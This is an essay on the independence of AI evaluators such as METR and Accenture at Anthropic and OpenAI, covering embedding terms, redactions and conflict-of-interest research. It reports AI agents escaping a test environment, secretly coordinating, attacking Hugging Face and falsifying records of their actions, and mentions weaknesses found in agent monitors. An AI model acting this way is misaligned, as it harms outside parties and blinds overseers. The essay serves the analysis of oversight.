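METR's formal reviews of Anthropic began with a safety argument that the company wrote itself. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything readers needed. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but stressed that commenting on a company's argument is different from investigating the risk independently.

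Over the next year METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. In a three-week exercise at each company, METR staff attacked the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and they found new weaknesses both times. A company has good reason to welcome this kind of bad news, because it can fix the weaknesses before an agent or a hacker exploits them.

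Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." In the same disclosure, METR said that it worked out of Constellation, a shared Berkeley office that also hosts some lab staff. This is more candid than most organizations would be. But the disclosure is general, so readers can't tell from it whether the person judging a lab's evidence is friends with the person who supplied it.

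### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun.

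Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, and Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence them. But it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

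Anthropic's announcement also said that evaluators need expertise and independence. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. Independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the conditions on shares and money. Operational dependence is harder to avoid for people who work at Anthropic's desks and on its computers, with access that Anthropic can switch off, though the company presumably means something narrower by the term.

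The first big test of these terms came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it was at best a partial trial of embedding. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

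METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Readers could not check much of the reasoning because, METR wrote, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative."

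Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and many people who want AI to slow down would agree with it. But a company protecting ordinary trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies without seeing the redacted text. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Since the purpose of embedding evaluators is to show them non-public information, that right can cover nearly everything in a report except its conclusions.

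METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It put this disclosure at the top of the page and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent deletion. But when a company can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's friendships with lab staff matter more. If all the data were public, a hostile statistician could check METR's calculations, and readers would not need to consider those friendships.

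A METR employee made a similar argument three weeks before the embedding began. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules, but AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. The field therefore needs the evidence to be public, so that researchers can argue about what it means and eventually agree on standards. The November redactions show how hard it is to get a company to make this evidence public, even one that invited the evaluators in.

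### Paying Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, September 2026) reported that Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, though it said in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that neither source exists yet.

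Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a damning report could embarrass Accenture in front of its own clients. This arrangement conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that a lab should have no other significant business with an evaluator it embeds. It's less clear whether it breaks Anthropic's own rule against financial dependence. Accenture would easily survive losing Anthropic's contract, but the people who run its new evaluation business might lose their jobs.

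Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that the funding is not as it should be. The excuse that no pooled fund exists is weaker, because a company willing to spend this much could have offered to start one and let others run it.

Accenture has far more employees than METR. Each side is expected to invest at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its record half-year. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR has a much longer public record of expertise than Accenture. Both evaluators have ties to Anthropic, as METR has friends at the company and Accenture has a commercial relationship with it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

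Having several evaluators makes it harder to hide a problem from all of them, but it also makes each one easier to replace. A company that disliked one evaluator's reports could give the next assignment to another without having to explain why.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators after several of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on the case with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms OpenAI had agreed to.

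OpenAI allowed alarming findings to be published. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also developed ways to falsify parts of the records of their actions.

However, the investigation covered only seven agreed questions, nearly all about the agents. One, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a sensible question, though a flawed test would also reflect less badly on OpenAI than a flawed model. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its planned fixes and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments.

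OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). In it, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's management came from OpenAI itself because the outsiders had agreed not to investigate its safeguards. Limiting an investigation's scope in this way can protect a company even if nobody alters the findings.

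The investigators also depended on OpenAI in practical ways. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity and ended with about 1,300, which substantially changed their understanding. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They couldn't question the main model involved, and there was so much material that they had to rely on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

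Redwood's part in the review introduced a different financial tie. According to Wijk and colleagues, Greenblatt was contracting with METR, which now lists him among its staff. Redwood gets large grants from Coefficient Giving, which gives it an indirect interest in Anthropic's success. No public evidence suggests that this made the review harsher on OpenAI, but an investigator with a similar link to OpenAI would surely have drawn complaints.

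### The case against METR

Gyges published the most direct attack on this arrangement in September 2026, after the proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and before METR's team moved in. Amodei had compared METR to a bank supervisor, which Gyges called a malicious lie. Gyges argued that a bank can't send its supervisors home, but METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice." Gyges lists this objection last and calls it the least important, but it is probably the best one in the essay, because it would still apply if METR's employees had never met anyone at Anthropic.

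Gyges emphasizes personal ties most. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and so might one whose managers had such a history with the company's managers. Gyges thinks METR would fail that standard and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to check its staff for conflicts of interest and publish the results. The suggestion is reasonable, and METR could afford it. Gyges is less careful in comparing the arrangement to an audit firm with an executive who "married your sister," because that refers to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, not METR.

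The argument about money is mixed. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and Gyges notes that these are worth millions of dollars. Tokens used to test a lab's model are hardly a gift, since the testing requires them, but METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which is a real subsidy. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had paid for, and suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits that this can't be proved. Even if the suspicion is right, it would tie METR to a funder with a stake in Anthropic, which is several steps removed from a tie to the company itself.

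Gyges is right that METR is tiny. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has more than 5,000. Six evaluators can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch a company of that size. They would mostly learn about a problem by being told or by happening to look in the right place.

In the first of his two essays, Bak-Coleman criticizes the field of AI evaluation as a whole more than the honesty of any one group. He found the same people at several of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Embedded evaluators are modeled on the resident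 inspectors at nuclear plants, and he doubts that the public would accept a nuclear inspector with this background.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some investors have given their shares to charity, or that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's choices, because oversight has to be honest and also look legitimate. That is fair, but he doesn't discuss anything the evaluators have published. A reasonable outsider deciding whether to trust METR would surely ask about its connections, and then whether it had ever told Anthropic something the company didn't want to hear.

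METR's defenders can point out that it never asked people to treat it as a regulator. Well before the embedding, it publicly denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, described that early work as informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. This weakens Gyges's accusation that METR became complicit by leaving Amodei's comparison uncorrected. METR also says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority and that it discloses any conflict it can't remove. These replies show good faith, but they don't answer the objection that METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

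### Findings Anthropic would not have wanted

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic more than once. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the risk. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

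Although METR needs labs to invite it back, it wrote bluntly that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated the changes, and told readers to rely on the original. That way, Anthropic could not quietly fix the text and make METR's criticisms look baseless. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic continued the relationship, later showing METR the private version of its next risk report and, in October, giving the team desks.

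The November publications contained more criticism. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference, which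 is a strong argument for having evaluators inside the labs.

So METR can publish some things Anthropic dislikes. But some of these findings hurt the company less than it might seem. The estimate that its progress had doubled came out two weeks before its stock market listing, and investors may have found it more exciting than frightening. Amodei had also already named AI's role in building its successors as his first concern. The finding about the warning threshold was more awkward, because it implied that Anthropic's public account had been too reassuring. METR still agreed that the risk was low, as it had in October 2025 and May 2026, and it may have been right every time.

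A much more damaging finding would be that one lab is clearly more dangerous than its rivals, or that it should stop using its best model. METR has been wary of the first kind, and said in its report on four companies that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on safety. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that it should stop using its best Claude model. Removing the team would look terrible after Amodei's public promise. But Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and a company could honour that general pledge while replacing METR with Accenture.

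## How money and friendship bias honest judgement

METR could publish everything it believes about Anthropic and still mislead its readers, if working beside the company's staff has changed what it believes. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People weigh evidence, usually without noticing, in a way that favours the conclusion they want. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realize how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them. The best evidence comes from research outside AI safety, on people bargaining over a road accident, auditing imaginary companies and testing drugs, so some of it applies to AI safety better than the rest.

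### Two sides of the same accident

In a 1993 experiment, 160 students read the same file about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to the role of plaintiff or defendant, then asked them to guess the judge's award and name a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that the plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher on average than the defendants', and their fair settlements $17,709 higher. Both gaps were large relative to the judge's actual award of $30,560. Pairs of students whose assessments were further apart bargained longer and failed to agree more often.

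Stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to settle, so a later version of the experiment varied only the point at which students learned their side. Some learned it before reading the file, and others after reading it and making their estimates. The design assumes that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Students who knew their side from the start failed to settle more often than the others. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They considered the replication a success, but their own statistical analysis gave more support to there being no effect, so the size of this bias is quite uncertain.

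This bias also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who disagreed about which other districts were fair comparisons. But real negotiators may choose a convenient comparison on purpose, while the students guessing a judge's award had no reason to skew their guesses deliberately.

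Warning people about the bias didn't help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, recall that people who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were not. Making people write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Among 98 business students, 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle without this exercise, compared with 1 of 23 who did it. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it.

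Later results were less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky tried the exercise on 468 law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of what was fair. Other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic resembles this exercise because it lists many reasons to distrust the company. Writing it may have made his forecasts more accurate without changing his sense of how much risk a company may fairly impose on everyone else.

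Babcock and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous accident, because people can fool themselves more easily when the facts are unclear. The evidence about whether an AI model would try to escape human control is at least as unclear. They also thought a litigant would need many disappointing verdicts to discover the bias, and might blame the judges anyway. Someone who underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe may not find out until it is too late to prevent one. However, unlike most safety researchers, the students were trying to beat an opponent.

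### What auditors privately believe

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors, whose job is to be impartial, the debatable accounts of five imaginary companies. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved 29 percent of the accounts, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

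An 8-point difference is about one extra approval in every twelve or thirteen accounts. That is modest, but it appeared even though there was no real client to please and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias," and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

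This doesn't prove that the auditors believed their own verdicts, so Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each publicly advised by an agent. Each agent then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million chosen by a panel of professors. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

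In both experiments, the agents privately favoured the side they worked for. In one, some agents received a fixed fee, some a smaller fee plus a commission, and some a smaller fee plus the chance of more business from the same client. In the other, some agents never met their clients, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. Neither the type of pay nor the chat made a detectable difference to the agents' private estimates.

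These results give some support to the Anthropic employee who said his shares barely affected his decisions. They are less reassuring for METR, because they suggest that refusing a company's money may not protect an evaluator who has come to feel part of the company's team. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it would have detected only a large effect of pay or friendliness. The payments were a few dollars and the friendly contact was a chat about hobbies, so the experiments don't show that years of sharing a house, a marriage, or a few million dollars in stock would be harmless.

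The agents were biased toward the number that the person they worked for wanted, whether high or low. This suggests that a researcher who feels answerable to a donor who wants the labs restrained will tend to overstate the danger, as will the staff of PauseAI US, whose job is to argue for a halt. METR's team at Anthropic could feel pressure in both directions, since it works among the company's employees but depends on donors who worry about AI.

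### When disclosure makes advice worse

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). Disclosure is meant to let people discount what they hear by roughly the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether they do in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins.

The experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, had 147 students. Some, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and sent an estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed too high. Half of the advisers with this conflict had to include a prominent note explaining how they were paid. The jars held $18.16 on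 average.

| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | $6.69 |

Advisers' estimates were $4 higher when their conflict of interest was disclosed, but the estimators discounted the advice by less than an extra $2.50, so their guesses were less accurate than those of people who had no warning. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew about the conflict.

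Most people in the coin experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Because of this flaw, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when they kept their conflict of interest secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but disclosure had again made the advice worse.

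People also struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another test, Cain and Moore gave 112 students figures that were far too high or too low for quantities such as the US population. They warned some students that the figures came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

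Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, something advisers rarely do in medicine and probably rarely do in AI safety. Reputation may keep advisers honest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a similar experiment with coin jars in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

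The coin advisers were anonymous and knew they were misleading people for money. Safety researchers sign their work and their critics remember what they say, so they have more to lose by exaggerating after a disclosure. The estimators' difficulty in knowing how far to discount advice applies more readily to the safety community. When Holden Karnofsky opens a meeting by saying that he is married to Anthropic's president, his listeners can't know whether to discount his views by a tenth or a half. Some may even trust him more for being frank.

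### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much more data on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, for example, about two-thirds of the company-funded ones would.

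Poor methods don't explain the difference. The review's journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that company-funded studies did about as well as others on most standard quality checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting the treatment. Someone who checked only the methods of a company's study could easily miss whatever was biasing its results.

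More recent trials follow a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders.

Only some of this is bias in honest judgement. A company may pay for large trials only when it already has good reason to think the drug works, or may deliberately compare it with a weak rival. Conclusions also matched results 17 percent less often in company-funded studies than in other studies, though only six papers covered this. That finding is more relevant here because the researchers had the data in front of them and still tended to describe it differently. The review could not establish whether company funding affects what studies report about harm, which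 would have been the most useful comparison for AI safety.

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models are the closest match to these studies. In May 2026, METR's main complaint about one such report was that its evidence didn't adequately support its reassuring conclusion, a problem that drug studies can also have. Accenture, which Anthropic will pay to evaluate its models, is in a similar position to a medical researcher paid by a drug's maker. The comparison doesn't fit Coefficient Giving, because it does not make AI models and has not asked its grantees to find them safe. AI evaluators may have more room for bias than medical researchers because they have few settled standards for what to measure or how to interpret the results.

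### Corporate gifts and university research

Before a US agency finishes a new regulation, anyone can send it comments. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), compared these comments with records of companies' charitable grants. Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final regulation was more similar to the company's comments.

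This is the best evidence from another field that grants change what nonprofits say in public. It isn't conclusive, because a company that expects a regulation may give money to groups that already agree with the company. The grant might then pay for a comment the group already wanted to write. Even then, regulators could mistake the company's allies for independent voices.

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action fits this pattern well, since the company has a direct interest in the rules the group campaigns for. Grants from Good Ventures fit it less well because, even if the foundation holds Anthropic shares, it isn't lobbying for the company and then paying other groups to repeat the message.

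Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It examined computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding it could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This finding does not show whether the money affected their conclusions. The tobacco analogy also does not fit the frontier labs well, because tobacco companies paid for research to create doubt about whether smoking was dangerous, whereas Anthropic's founders have warned about their own product for years.

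Industry ties may have more influence on what researchers choose to study than on what they conclude, as the 2026 analysis of social media research suggested. In AI safety, a researcher who hopes to work with a lab could honestly report every weakness in its monitoring systems but never study whether the lab should be training the models at all. This omission is harder to notice than a softened conclusion because there is no paper to criticize.

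Nearly all the sponsors in these studies wanted a favourable answer. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, but Moskovitz has said that the labs should slow down, and Tallinn pays for campaigns to make them do so. People who depend on such donors might criticize the labs to please them, or might worry about the value of the shares that pay for the grants. None of the studies covers a sponsor who profits from a product and also wants it restrained.

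### How much to discount

The findings justify giving slightly less weight to judgements by people with close ties to a lab, but not ignoring them. Suppose that half of the labs' safety claims are sound, and that a neutral evaluator endorses 80 percent of the sound claims and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Suppose also that an evaluator with ties to the lab endorses 8 percentage points more of both, the difference Moore and colleagues found among auditors. A claim then has an 80 percent chance of being sound if the neutral evaluator endorses it, and a 76 percent chance if the evaluator with ties does.

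By contrast, ties to a lab make an evaluator's criticism of it more credible. A claim has an 80 percent chance of being unsound if the neutral evaluator rejects it, and an 86 percent chance if the evaluator with ties does. METR's criticisms of Anthropic therefore deserve a little extra weight, for the same reason that its reassurances deserve a little less. The 8-point figure used here comes from accountants reading hypothetical accounts, and the right figure for someone married to a lab's president could be much larger.

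How much readers discount a claim because of the speaker's ties to a lab should also depend on the kind of claim. Motivated reasoning can affect a verdict that the overall risk is "low" much more than a count of how many AI agents joined an attack. People's assurances that they have corrected for their ties shouldn't reduce the discount much, since participants in Moore's experiments badly underestimated their bias even when they were paid to be accurate.

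A small bias matters more when many people share it. If ten evaluators make unrelated mistakes, their average will usually be closer to the truth than most of their individual judgements. If all ten have friends at the same lab and are slightly too generous to it, their average will be too generous, and because they agree, the mistake will look like a consensus.

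## Whether organizations with lab ties criticize the labs less

In experiments, people tend to favour the side they work for, so one would expect safety groups with ties to a lab to criticize it less. Two events in 2026 help test this because they gave everyone in the field the same thing to react to. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and in November the Center for AI Safety invited people to sign a statement condemning the company.

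### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* went online on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI escaping human control yet races to build it first. It accuses the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is recklessly trying to amass power.

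The Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing a statement, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter, that the center led the statement. They also wrote that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported the center's three main charges, which were that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

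The lobbying charge came soon after a draft federal bill leaked to the press in October. Anthropic had shared the draft, which would have overridden much state AI law, with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft only put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and left out some things the company wanted.

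The statement's website displays 92 of the names. Many belong to professors of mathematics, law or philosophy with no role in AI safety. Signatories from the safety community include the heads of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

Nobody from METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, is on the displayed list. METR and Apollo need the labs' cooperation, and Redwood gets large grants from Coefficient Giving. But Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in protest, aren't on it either, and all three have openly criticized the company. A missing name is therefore weak evidence that someone was afraid to sign, and some of these people may have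 signed, since the site doesn't display every signatory's name.

### What Hendrycks says people told him

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claims that some safety organizations privately agreed with the statement but didn't sign it because they were afraid of losing relationships or funding. If he is right, this is the kind of gap between private and public opinion that self-censorship would produce. But his claim can't be verified, because he named no group and described no threat.

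He was also the person asking for signatures. Someone turning down a colleague may well say "I agree, but my funders would hate it" because that is kinder than calling the text unfair. An organizer would also rather believe that people were afraid to sign his statement than that they disliked it.

Researchers could have had several reasons not to sign the statement. The word "quietly" is hard to defend if it refers to the February revision, which Anthropic announced, explained at length and discussed with *Time* magazine. The statement also makes a claim about Anthropic's motives that outsiders can't easily verify. Someone could agree with every factual charge and still not want to appear beside Verdon, or to single out Anthropic while OpenAI and xAI were racing too. Researchers are also often reluctant to sign statements written by other people, because they would have worded them differently.

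METR had a particular reason to refuse. It had just agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, and six of its staff were working inside the company as evaluators. Signing would have looked like judging the company before the evaluation was finished. One METR employee has described the group's approach as "boring and neutral" and said it tries to explain rather than persuade. METR would probably have declined to sign a similar statement about any lab.

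Still, Hendrycks could be right about some groups. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with companies affected one of its reports, so it is believable that an evaluator would fear losing those relationships. The fear of losing funding is also plausible, though perhaps more with future funders than existing ones. A small charity hoping for some of the shares that Anthropic's employees had pledged had an obvious reason to stay off the list.

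Hendrycks has his own ties to Anthropic's rivals. In 2023 he became the safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a one-dollar salary and no shares. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells safety testing to AI companies, and said in 2024 that he would give up his stake. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. Hendrycks's one-dollar salary gives him no financial reason to attack Anthropic, but critics who worry about METR's friendships at Anthropic should also worry about an adviser to an Anthropic competitor.

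His ties matter little to the statement itself, because readers can check each charge against public documents. They matter more to his account of private conversations, which rests only on his word. If even one safety group said publicly that it had wanted to sign but was afraid to, that would be stronger evidence than many anonymous accounts.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test because people could react in their own words. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model was about to become too capable for its safeguards, but a footnote allowed the company to relax those safeguards if a rival was pressing ahead without similar ones.

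Version 3.0 took effect on February 24 and removed the pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. For example, protecting its models from theft by hostile governments became a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals.

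Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Criticism also came from people who care less about catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm that existing AI does. The table lists some of these reactions, harsher ones first, along with each person's lab ties.

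| Who | Reaction | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | He had been right to call the policy empty | MIRI had Open Philanthropy grants, then lost Good Ventures' support |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Summed up Anthropic's attitude to its old promises as "Nvm" | Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute |
| Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now Institute | Anthropic is dropping a pretence | Outside the safety community |
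| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cambridge | Anthropic used the commitments to recruit staff and dismiss critics | Formerly ran a research centre that Tallinn co-founded |
| Oliver Habryka, LessWrong | Anthropic broke a promise it should never have made | Lost Good Ventures' support; Moskovitz later helped pay for his new fund |
| Chris Painter, METR | Society is unprepared for the risks; the new transparency is welcome | METR needs access to Anthropic |
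| Williams and Freund, GovAI | Negative at first, then more positive | GovAI has had Open Philanthropy grants |
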